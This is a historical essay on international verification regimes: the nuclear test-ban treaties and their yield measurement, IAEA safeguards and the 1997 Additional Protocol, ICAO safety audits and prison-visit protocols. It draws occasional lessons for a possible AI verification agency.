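In March 1974 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in principle to limit the size of underground tests. President Nixon was due in Moscow that summer, and both leaders wanted something to sign. Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the two delegations wrote the treaty in five weeks. His Soviet counterpart, Timerbaev (2007), adds in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that officials printed the text on treaty paper with the limit left blank. The leaders filled in 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that Nixon had first proposed 100, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150.

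The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed on 3 July 1974, contained some verification. Each side would use national technical means, mainly seismic stations outside the other's borders, and promised not to interfere with the other's. A protocol committed both to exchange geological data about their test sites and the true yields of some past explosions, so each could calibrate its instruments. But no inspector would visit a weapons test. A companion treaty of 1976 covered nuclear explosions for engineering projects, such as digging canals. It provided for on-site inspections of large group explosions, though neither side ever needed them.

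The exchange of data was to begin only after ratification, and the United States did not ratify. President Gerald Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in 1976, but it did not vote on them. Jimmy Carter preferred to pursue a full ban. Ronald Reagan opposed further limits on testing and said that the existing one could not be verified. Such doubts delayed the data exchange that would have reduced them. Meanwhile, both countries had announced that they would respect the 150-kiloton limit anyway, and they did so for 14 years, mostly without the data their negotiators had thought essential for checking it.

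### How large was the explosion?

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield in two steps. They first measure the waves that reach distant stations and calculate a magnitude, m. They then work back to the yield with a formula based on past explosions of known size:

m = a + b log q + c

Here q is the yield in kilotons, a and b are constants, and c is a correction for the rock under the test site. The Americans had derived their formula mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces stronger waves there, and without the right correction a legal Soviet test could appear to violate the treaty.

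American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. An Air Force panel agreed in 1977 that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields. For the Alaskan test, half the necessary correction would have brought the estimate down to about 155 kilotons, nearly double the true figure and just above the treaty's limit.

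Throughout the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for these accusations, and Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also traced them to a failure to account properly for geology. According to Ifft, British seismologists had accounted for geology better, and the Americans eventually accepted that the lower British estimates were more accurate.

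Even with the right correction, the measurements would have varied at random. The United States described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that if a country set off many explosions of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of the measurements would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses warned Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might actually have been 300. But a government planning to cheat could not have counted on a low measurement. A 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and a 200-kiloton test about a 1 in 5 chance. Each further illegal test would have added to the risk of detection.

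The same errors made small violations almost impossible to prove, since half of all tests at exactly the legal limit of 150 kilotons would also measure above it. Bomb designers could not predict yields precisely either, so the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation, but not a few slight ones.

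The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered accuracy to within a factor of two good enough. They reasoned that seismic stations would detect sustained cheating, and that an occasional oversized test would bring little military advantage. By the 1980s seismologists could do better by combining different kinds of waves. Three independent measurements, each accurate to within a factor of two, together narrow the error to a factor of about 1.5. The Reagan administration nevertheless called the treaty unverifiable, because its standard for adequate verification had risen faster than the measurements had improved.

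### Two bombs and a crushed cable

In March 1986, Reagan offered to move ahead with ratification if the Soviet Union accepted CORRTEX, a method of measuring a test's yield (*Statement Announcing a United States Proposal on Nuclear Testing Limitations*, 1986). Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one holding the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The bomb's shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed indicates the yield. The administration expected the method to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, which would put most measurements of a 150-kiloton test between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

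CORRTEX worked only if the host let foreign technicians prepare for each test, so it could not detect a secret one. At yields near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance to the bomb by a metre could also change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

The Soviet Union did not accept the offer at once. In January 1987 Reagan told the Senate that Moscow had neither agreed to CORRTEX nor explained an acceptable alternative (Reagan Library, 1987). By then the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American organisation, had already made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Their May 1986 plan was for three seismic stations around the main test site in each country (NRDC, *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report*, 1986).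 The NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two governments agreed to compare their measurement methods on real nuclear explosions. In this Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations, using the method American officials had dismissed, put it at 140. The two results were compatible given CORRTEX's margin of error, and a single explosion could not show which method was better. But Ifft says both sides came away satisfied and more confident that they could verify the treaty.

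President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol on 1 June 1990. The text in University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974) bases each side's rights on the yield that the other plans for a test:

| Planned yield | What the other side may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 35 kilotons | Usually watch only from outside, with national technical means |
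| Above 35 and up to 50 kilotons | Inspect the site before the test and collect data on the rock and the hole |
| Above 50 and up to 150 kilotons | Measure the shock wave with a cable, or inspect the site instead; also record the test at seismic stations inside the country |
| Above 150 kilotons | The treaty forbids the test |

Setting these triggers far below the legal limit made cheating harder. A government could previously have hidden a 300-kiloton test by muffling it until it looked like 150, but now it would have to make the test look like about 35 to avoid an inspection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought muffling a test that much would require a huge underground cavity that would take years to dig and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A country also could not avoid measurement by keeping its tests small, because if it held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons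 in any of the first five years, the other side could still use the cable method on two of its largest. To protect secrets, the host could escort the visitors everywhere and examine their equipment.

The Senate gave its consent unanimously in September 1990, and the treaty and protocol took effect together on 11 December. Soviet teams measured two more American explosions before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The Americans never got to use the rights they had spent years demanding, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks before the treaty took effect.

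### Did withholding ratification work?

The United States refused to ratify until it got better verification, and the Soviet Union agreed, probably more for the prospect of talks on ending nuclear tests than for ratification itself. Ratification alone would have gained Moscow little, since both countries were already observing the limit. Gorbachev wanted a full ban, and had stopped Soviet testing for 19 months from August 1985 in the hope that the United States would join him. In October 1986 the White House promised that once both treaties had adequate verification and were ratified, it would propose talks on limiting and ultimately ending tests (Reagan Library, 1986).

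The change in Soviet leadership also mattered. The Reagan administration had decided in the early 1980s not to consider ratification without better verification, but it made little progress until Gorbachev took power in 1985. The agreement on the experiment came out of the same summit at which he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which provided for inspectors. Van der Vink and Paine cite a Soviet foreign ministry official who said that Moscow did not want to offend Washington over testing while it sought cuts in long-range nuclear weapons and in conventional forces in Europe.

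The end of the Cold War does not fully explain this, however. The two countries measured each other's bombs more than a year before the Berlin Wall fell, and earlier Soviet governments had agreed to some foreign monitoring. In 1976 they agreed to on-site inspections of large engineering explosions. In 1979 they accepted an American proposal for a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, but the United States decided not to supply the equipment after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

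Some of the resistance was American. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a full ban used verification as an excuse for delay. They quote a former Pentagon official who said in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because discussing CORRTEX took up time that might otherwise go towards a full ban. Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for NRDC, so neither was neutral. Still, when Bush submitted the treaties in 1990, his administration said it would not consider further limits until after an unspecified period of implementation. Reagan had also opposed a call by the House of Representatives in February 1986 for immediate ratification without changes to verification.

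Withholding ratification probably helped Reagan get CORRTEX in particular, but Gorbachev's arrival better explains why the Soviet Union agreed to any on-site measurement of weapons tests. The tactic also delayed the exchange of calibration data until June 1988, and in the meantime the United States kept making accusations that the data might have helped to settle.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

Scientists had been preparing to verify a full ban since 1976, when the disarmament committee in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. Their task was to work out how countries could share seismic data and use it to locate suspicious events, not to decide whether governments should ban testing.

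The group tested its ideas on real earthquakes and explosions. In its first worldwide trial, in 1984, national centres exchanged basic measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and size. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the recordings themselves, so that analysts elsewhere could check the readings. A third trial began in 1995 with a prototype international data centre near Washington, and ran while diplomats negotiated the treaty.

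This work was more practical than that of the biological weapons experts, who assessed 21 possible measures mainly on paper in 1992 and 1993. It also continued through most of the 1980s, when there were no negotiations on a full ban. Daley cites the group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, though he thinks an AI counterpart would have to move much faster. The group made a treaty easier to write, but it could not persuade governments to negotiate one. They began negotiating in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the main nuclear powers apart from China had paused their testing. The US Congress had also passed a law in 1992 that, according to diplomats' recollections published by ADST (2016), in effect required the administration to conclude a full ban by 30 September 1996.

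Countries negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, six days before the American deadline.

### A network without a treaty in force

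The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and has built-in verification. Its plan calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. Of the stations, 170 record tremors, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Some of the 80 also detect radioactive gases, which can confirm that an underground explosion was nuclear. A preparatory commission in Vienna, funded by the states that have signed, has built most of this network, about 300 stations by Baker's estimate. He found no known major failure in its record. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) concludes that the network can reliably detect all but the smallest nuclear tests.

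North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, announced six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network's stations detected all of them. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton, and the network was far from complete, but more than 20 stations recorded the explosion. Two weeks later, a station in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. The network found no such gases after the 2009 test, and after the 2013 test a Japanese station took 55 days to detect them. This is a good record, but North Korea was not trying to hide that it was testing, and a small explosion muffled in a cavity would be harder to detect. Detection also did not stop North Korea, which went on to conduct its largest test in 2017.

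The organisation can inspect the site of a suspicious event only once the treaty is in force, and only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree. Staff have rehearsed these inspections in large field exercises but have no right to carry out a real one.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s have all ratified it. This rule was meant to include every country able to build a bomb, but it gives each of the 44 a veto. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. Nine of the 44 ratifications are therefore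 missing, and as of 2026 the treaty is not in force.

Russia remains a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running. But while the treaty lacks full legal force, the network depends on the goodwill of the countries that host it. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test range released radiation, several Russian air-sampling stations temporarily stopped sending data to Vienna. A Russian deputy foreign minister said sharing the data was voluntary.

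## Nuclear safeguards, promised in 1968 and strengthened in 1997

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars every other member from acquiring them. Unlike the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it took effect before anyone had written the rules for checking its members, in 1970. Its negotiators left those rules for later, but they required the non-nuclear members to accept verification, chose a body to carry it out and set a deadline.

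### A duty with a deadline

Article III requires each non-nuclear member to accept checks, known as safeguards, on all the nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes. It assigns these checks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments had set up in 1957 and which some proposals for an AI agency use as their model. The IAEA already had inspectors, but it says its agreements before 1972 covered only specified materials, equipment and plants.

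The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* took effect on 5 March 1970. It gave its first members 180 days to start negotiating safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency and another 18 months, until about 1 March 1972, to bring them into force. A state that joins later must start negotiating by the day it joins.

VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2019) calls the treaty a framework. IAEA officials had to draft the detailed rules and get the agency's Board of Governors to agree to them. Each member would then conclude its own agreement with the agency, so a reluctant state could delay only its own inspections.

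### The committee that wrote the rules

In April 1970 the board set up a Safeguards Committee open to all IAEA members, and between 40 and 50 usually attended. Ungerer (1971) describes their disagreements in *Safeguards*, a set of recollections by five participants. Countries with little nuclear activity wanted to finish quickly. Several countries with large nuclear industries had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they had seen acceptable safeguards. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their commercial secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-armed countries escaped inspection.

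The industrial states had a strong bargaining position in 1970, because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was worth much less without the countries most able to build them. They withheld ratification to limit verification, while the United States later withheld ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to strengthen it. After 82 sessions, the committee produced a model agreement that both groups could accept. The board approved the last part on 20 April 1971, about ten months before the deadline.

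The IAEA published the model agreement as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). It works much like a financial audit. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them against what is in the plant. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 2,000 and ships out 1,900. It should have 600 left. If inspectors measure 597, they have to work out whether the difference comes from measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. They may examine records, take samples and make their own measurements, and they use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

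The agreement limits inspections, as the industrial states had wanted. Inspectors normally go only to "strategic points", the places in a plant where they can most easily measure or observe the material. A state can reject a particular inspector. The agreement also caps the time spent on routine inspections. For a large plant handling plutonium, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of the kilograms it holds or processes, so a plant with 400 kilograms gets at most 600 inspector-days and one with 1,600 kilograms gets at most 1,200.

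The agency can ask for a "special inspection" if routine visits do not give it enough information. But Ryukichi Imai, a Japanese participant who wrote alongside Ungerer, said safeguards were meant to deter states from diverting material, not to catch them doing it. He also regretted that the committee had run short of time and left much to later technical arrangements.

Most of the original members missed the deadline. Canada's agreement took effect on 21 February 1972, about a week early, according to an IAEA status list. Iran's took effect in May 1974, two years late, and Cameroon's in December 2004. The treaty set no penalty for lateness, though many of the latecomers had little for inspectors to see. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists three members that had no agreement in force at the end of 2024: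 Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Somalia had been a member since 1970, so it was about 54 years late.

### What the accounts left out in Iraq

Iraq met the deadline when its agreement took effect on 29 February 1972. Inspectors regularly checked the declared fuel at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to admit inspectors with much wider powers. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope needed for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not visited.

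An audit of declared material can't detect undeclared material. If a state secretly enriches other uranium, inspectors can account for all of the declared 600 kilograms and find nothing wrong. Iraq was legally obliged to declare all its nuclear material, but the inspectors had few ways to find out that it had not.

North Korea soon provided a harder test. It joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors then found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The request did not get inspectors into the sites, but it meant the agency had an open refusal, not just a suspicion, to report to the Security Council.

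### What the agency could do without new consent

An IAEA booklet divides these reforms into measures the agency could take under existing agreements and measures that needed new legal authority. The agreements already covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, including material that a state had failed to declare, so the agency could look for signs of it. It began to make more use of satellite images, published research and information from other governments. Its inspectors could also take environmental samples at places they were already entitled to visit. They wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enriched particles in a plant that supposedly handles only natural uranium would need explaining.

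The committee of 1970 had left room for new methods in the IAEA model agreement, which requires the agency to "take full account of technological developments in the field of safeguards". Inspectors could therefore use particle analysis 25 years later, whether or not anyone on the committee had foreseen it.

The agency also began to receive plans for new plants sooner. States had originally sent design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, when a plant might be almost finished. In 1992 the board asked for the information as soon as a government decided to build. This rule, known as modified Code 3.1, is part of the technical arrangements attached to each safeguards agreement, so states could adopt it without ratifying anything.

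### What the 1997 protocol added

The agency still had no general right to visit places without declared nuclear material or to require reports about them. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which fills many of these gaps in states that accept it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes it as a legal document that the agency negotiates with each state individually. The protocol aims to give the agency a fuller picture of the state's whole nuclear programme.

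Under the protocol, states must declare much more. They report on uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, research on making or reprocessing nuclear fuel even if it uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts. They also report exports of specialised equipment and their nuclear plans for the next ten years. An analyst can then look for mismatches, such as a factory that makes far more centrifuge parts than the country's declared enrichment plant could use.

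The protocol allows inspectors to follow up such questions in person, which it calls complementary access. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door. The host may use managed access to protect commercial secrets. If the host cannot provide access to some places away from nuclear sites, such as a parts factory, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the question another way.

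The protocol also lets the agency take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. Sampling the air or water across a whole region to find a hidden plant requires further approval from the board. Inspectors therefore still need some reason to pick a place and cannot search a country at will.

### Three-quarters of the world

Australia signed its protocol on 23 September 1997, the day the board approved it, and brought it into force that December. Most states took longer. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA (2025) counted 144 protocols in force, 138 of them in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the type the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its non-nuclear members. In June 2026, Shimizu (2026), a Japanese diplomat, told the IAEA board that 140 states had both. That is about three-quarters of the 188 countries without nuclear weapons that the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor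 surveys.

Brazil is one of the most important holdouts from the protocol, because it enriches uranium and is building a nuclear-powered submarine. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil considers the protocol voluntary and opposes making it the standard for safeguards. Brazil has also objected to taking on further duties while the nuclear powers are slow to disarm. Argentina, which shares a nuclear accounting agency with Brazil, has not accepted the protocol either. Egypt refuses to accept it while Israel, its nuclear-armed neighbour, stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

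Algeria signed an additional protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Syria has no additional protocol, and the agency has unresolved questions about its past nuclear work. The European Union (2026) urged the new Syrian government to accept a protocol to rebuild confidence.

Governments have not agreed on what to call a safeguards agreement combined with a protocol. Shimizu's statement described it as "the current verification standard". An early draft for the treaty's 2026 review conference called it the "enhanced verification standard" for states that had accepted both, but the final draft left this out, according to *International safeguards at 2026 NPT*, a blog post by soldierofthepen (2026), who regrets the omission. The conference ended on 22 May without agreement, the third in a row to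 fail (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

Even small changes take decades when each state has to consent. The agency once offered countries with very little nuclear material a "small quantities protocol", which suspended most of their inspections. In 2005 its board judged the original text a weakness and approved a stricter one. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 15 states still had the original version at the end of 2024. The agency no longer draws conclusions about whether such states are complying.

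### How Iran gained and ended wider inspections

Iran signed an additional protocol on 18 December 2003, after the agency had uncovered years of undeclared nuclear work. It never ratified the protocol but agreed to apply it provisionally, as if it were in force. Iran stopped in February 2006, when the agency's board referred its case to the Security Council. It started again in January 2016 under a deal that limited its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions.

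The United States left that deal in 2018. In December 2020 the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the wider inspections unless sanctions were lifted, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran no longer updated its wider declarations or allowed complementary access, and inspectors could no longer see the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, although the agency maintains that no state can drop that rule on its own.

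Ordinary inspections continued until the war of June 2025. On 12 June the board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on a way to resume inspections. In November the agency's head told the board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged plants but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding more information. It still let inspectors into undamaged sites after that, according to the agency head's March 2026 statement (IAEA, 2026). New American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026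 halted all inspections. Since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

The agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Its head has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Inspectors would normally verify such material every month, but they do not know where it is now. They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told them about the plant in June 2025, and they were due to visit it on the day the Israeli attacks began. Under modified Code 3.1, Iran should have sent the agency the design when it decided to build the plant.

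Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and insisted that nobody should misuse what inspectors learn. The fear of such misuse is central to Coe and Vaynman's model. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors' return.

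### Growth by consent

The record since 1968 suggests that an existing body with a broad mandate can expand its verification. The IAEA began environmental sampling without a new treaty, and when it did need new powers, states could accept them one at a time. Brazil's refusal did not stop Australia from accepting them, whereas the American refusal in the biological weapons talks ended the protocol for everyone. The expansion was slow, however. The agency had inspected Iraq for almost two decades before a war revealed the weakness in its methods, and the remedy took another six years to write.

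The record of which states accepted the 1997 protocol is less encouraging. South Africa, Libya and Iraq did so only after giving up their weapons programmes. Iran offered its acceptance as a concession in negotiations and stopped applying the protocol when the bargain failed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Optional safeguards work best with states that want to prove they are complying, which excludes many of the states that others most want to inspect.

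Making the protocol compulsory would have solved only part of this problem. If Iran had ratified it, Iran's decision to stop applying it in 2021 would have been a breach, and other governments would have had a stronger legal case four years before the war. But Iran's 1974 agreement already requires it to admit inspectors to the bombed sites, and Iran still refuses. North Korea also had a binding agreement when it turned inspectors away in 1993.

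Refusing the protocol does have consequences. Without it, the agency will not give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear material, and some suppliers, including Australia, make the protocol a condition of selling uranium. These consequences have probably led some governments to join, but they matter less to a state that already has its own uranium and centrifuges, as Iran does.

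## Aviation safety audits and prison visits added to older treaties

The United States has used trade to promote inspection, as have the uranium suppliers that insist on the 1997 nuclear protocol. In 1992 it began restricting flights by airlines from countries that failed its safety assessments. By 1999 every party to the 1944 aviation treaty had to accept international safety audits. By contrast, governments that wanted to add prison visits to the UN convention against torture outvoted those that did not, and then opened their own prisons under a separate protocol.

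### American ratings for foreign regulators

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, to write common standards for things like pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. Each government had to make its own airlines meet the standards. It certified its own pilots and aircraft, and other members generally had to accept the certificates. Nobody from outside checked whether the government was doing the work needed to justify those certificates.

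After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to plan its own checks. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), its staff visited 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. Their findings led the agency to establish the programme formally in August 1992.

The FAA assesses the government authority that supervises an airline, not the airline itself, so one assessment covers every carrier the authority licenses. It uses ICAO's standards, which the other country has already promised to meet, instead of American ones.

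The rating matters because a foreign airline needs a permit from the US Department of Transportation, which asks the FAA to evaluate the country's aviation authority before issuing one. Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1, and those that do not are in Category 2. International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1* explains that while Israel was in Category 2, its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new services. American airlines also could not sell seats on Israeli airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

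The FAA began publishing its ratings in 1994, when two-thirds of the authorities it had assessed were deficient. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2022), and the FAA cites this as evidence that the programme works. The comparison makes the programme look a little better than it is, because the FAA rates only countries with some commercial link to the United States, and since 2022 it has dropped a country from the list after two years without one. A government that gives up on the American market disappears from the figures. The improvement is probably real, but it shows only what happened in countries that had access to that market to lose.

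In 2022 the FAA also began imposing the penalty earlier. It freezes a country's services at their current level as soon as it tells the country's aviation authority that it has selected the country for reassessment.

### From volunteers to every member

In 1992 ICAO's Assembly also recorded its concern that some members might be struggling to supervise their airlines, and asked others to help with money and expertise. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* recounts that in 1995 some states complained that ICAO had no way to make sure members were providing this supervision.

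From 1996, ICAO used voluntary contributions to assess any state that asked, looking only at pilots' licences, airline operations and the airworthiness of aircraft. It carried out 67 assessments in two years, which confirmed that poor supervision was a worldwide problem. In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal and recommended a mandatory programme. The Assembly endorsed it in October 1998 for all 185 members, and audits began in January 1999. Warwick, reporting on the Assembly at the time, wrote that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers, although ICAO could report a failing but could not ground an airline.

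The members did all this without amending the treaty. The Assembly passed a resolution, and ICAO's council approved a standard memorandum that every state had to sign unchanged, so no member could bargain for a less strict audit. Flight International reported that some governments still refused at times to recognise ICAO's right to audit them, on grounds of sovereignty. ICAO nevertheless completed its first round of audits and follow-up visits by 2004.

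An audit examines how well a government supervises aviation. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists the eight elements that ICAO considers critical:

- aviation legislation;
- operating regulations;
- the aviation authority and its functions;
- qualified and trained staff;
- technical guidance;
- licensing and certification;
- continuing surveillance;
- resolving safety concerns.

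Suppose a country's rules require an inspector to check every airline once a year. The auditors would check whether the law lets that inspector ground an unsafe aircraft, whether the country has enough inspectors, and whether the files show that the inspections took place and that the airlines fixed the problems they found. A country with excellent regulations can still do badly in the audit if it employs three inspectors and needs twelve.

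The programme grew once members had accepted it. In 2005 ICAO extended the audits to all its standards except those on security and border formalities. Until 2010 it carried out about 40 audits a year, and every member had to host at least one. Since 2013 it has used continuous monitoring to decide where to send auditors. In March 2023 it completed its 1,000th audit or related mission, in South Africa, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*.

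Members also agreed to disclose more of the results over time. In the voluntary stage, only the assessed state saw its report. From 1999 the other members received a summary, and after the 2005 expansion they received the whole report. In 2006 the heads of the aviation authorities agreed to put results on ICAO's public website. Since 2007 ICAO has also warned all members when a state leaves a "significant safety concern" unresolved, meaning that the state is not supervising its airlines properly. Anyone can now look up a country's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. Many governments would probably have stayed out in 1996 if they had expected this much disclosure.

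The average audit score reached 69% in 2025, according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The weakest areas were fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections, which are harder to improve than legislation. A determined government can raise its score quickly. Nigeria's rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). However, the scores measure supervision, and accident rates also depend on other things.

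It is hard to say how much the American ratings contributed to the mandatory audits. ICAO credits its members' own concerns and the results of the 67 assessments, and its accounts do not mention American pressure. But by 1998 governments already faced assessment by the FAA if their airlines wanted to fly to the United States, so an ICAO audit took away little more of their privacy. The two programmes now reinforce each other. The FAA counts bad ICAO findings among its reasons for reassessing a country, so an audit by an organisation with no power over airlines can stop an airline from opening new routes.

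### Prison visits, postponed on purpose

The UN adopted the Convention against Torture in December 1984. Its committee of ten experts reads reports that member states write about themselves. The committee can also investigate if it receives reliable information that a state practises torture systematically, though many people may already have suffered by that point. It can visit the state only with that state's consent.

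In 1976, Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Swiss banker who had decided to spend his retirement preventing torture, proposed that outside experts regularly visit places of detention everywhere, whether or not anyone had complained. He had concluded that the Red Cross's visits to prisoners of war and political prisoners were the most effective existing method of preventing torture.

Governments were already resisting a binding treaty on torture, and compulsory prison visits might have prevented its adoption. In 1978 Niall MacDermot, head of the human rights organisation the International Commission of Jurists, suggested putting the visits in an optional protocol. Costa Rica submitted a draft in 1980 and asked the UN to consider it only after the convention was finished. The *Draft Optional Protocol to the Draft International Convention against Torture* (UN Commission on Human Rights, 1980) would have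 let delegates enter any place of detention without notice, even in wartime.

During the delay, the supporters took the idea to the Council of Europe, which adopted a regional convention on prison visits in 1987. It took effect in February 1989, and its inspectors made their first visit, to Austria, in May 1990. A similar effort in the Americas failed. When Costa Rica submitted a new draft to the UN, it could point out that 19 European countries had already ratified the European convention (UN Commission on Human Rights' *Letter dated 15 January 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Costa Rica* (1991)).

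### Ten sessions and four votes

A working group open to all governments began drafting the protocol in October 1992, and most delegations expected to adopt it by consensus. The talks soon stalled over whether visitors could go anywhere without asking permission each time. humanrights.ch's *Optional Protocol* says opponents deliberately delayed them by reopening settled points and objecting to matters from years before. Staff of an organisation that campaigned for the protocol wrote part of this account, but the official record also shows the same few articles unresolved year after year.

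In 2001 Mexico broke the deadlock by proposing that each member also set up its own national visiting body. The chair, Elizabeth Odio Benito of Costa Rica, combined this proposal with the international visits in her own complete text, which she presented in January 2002.

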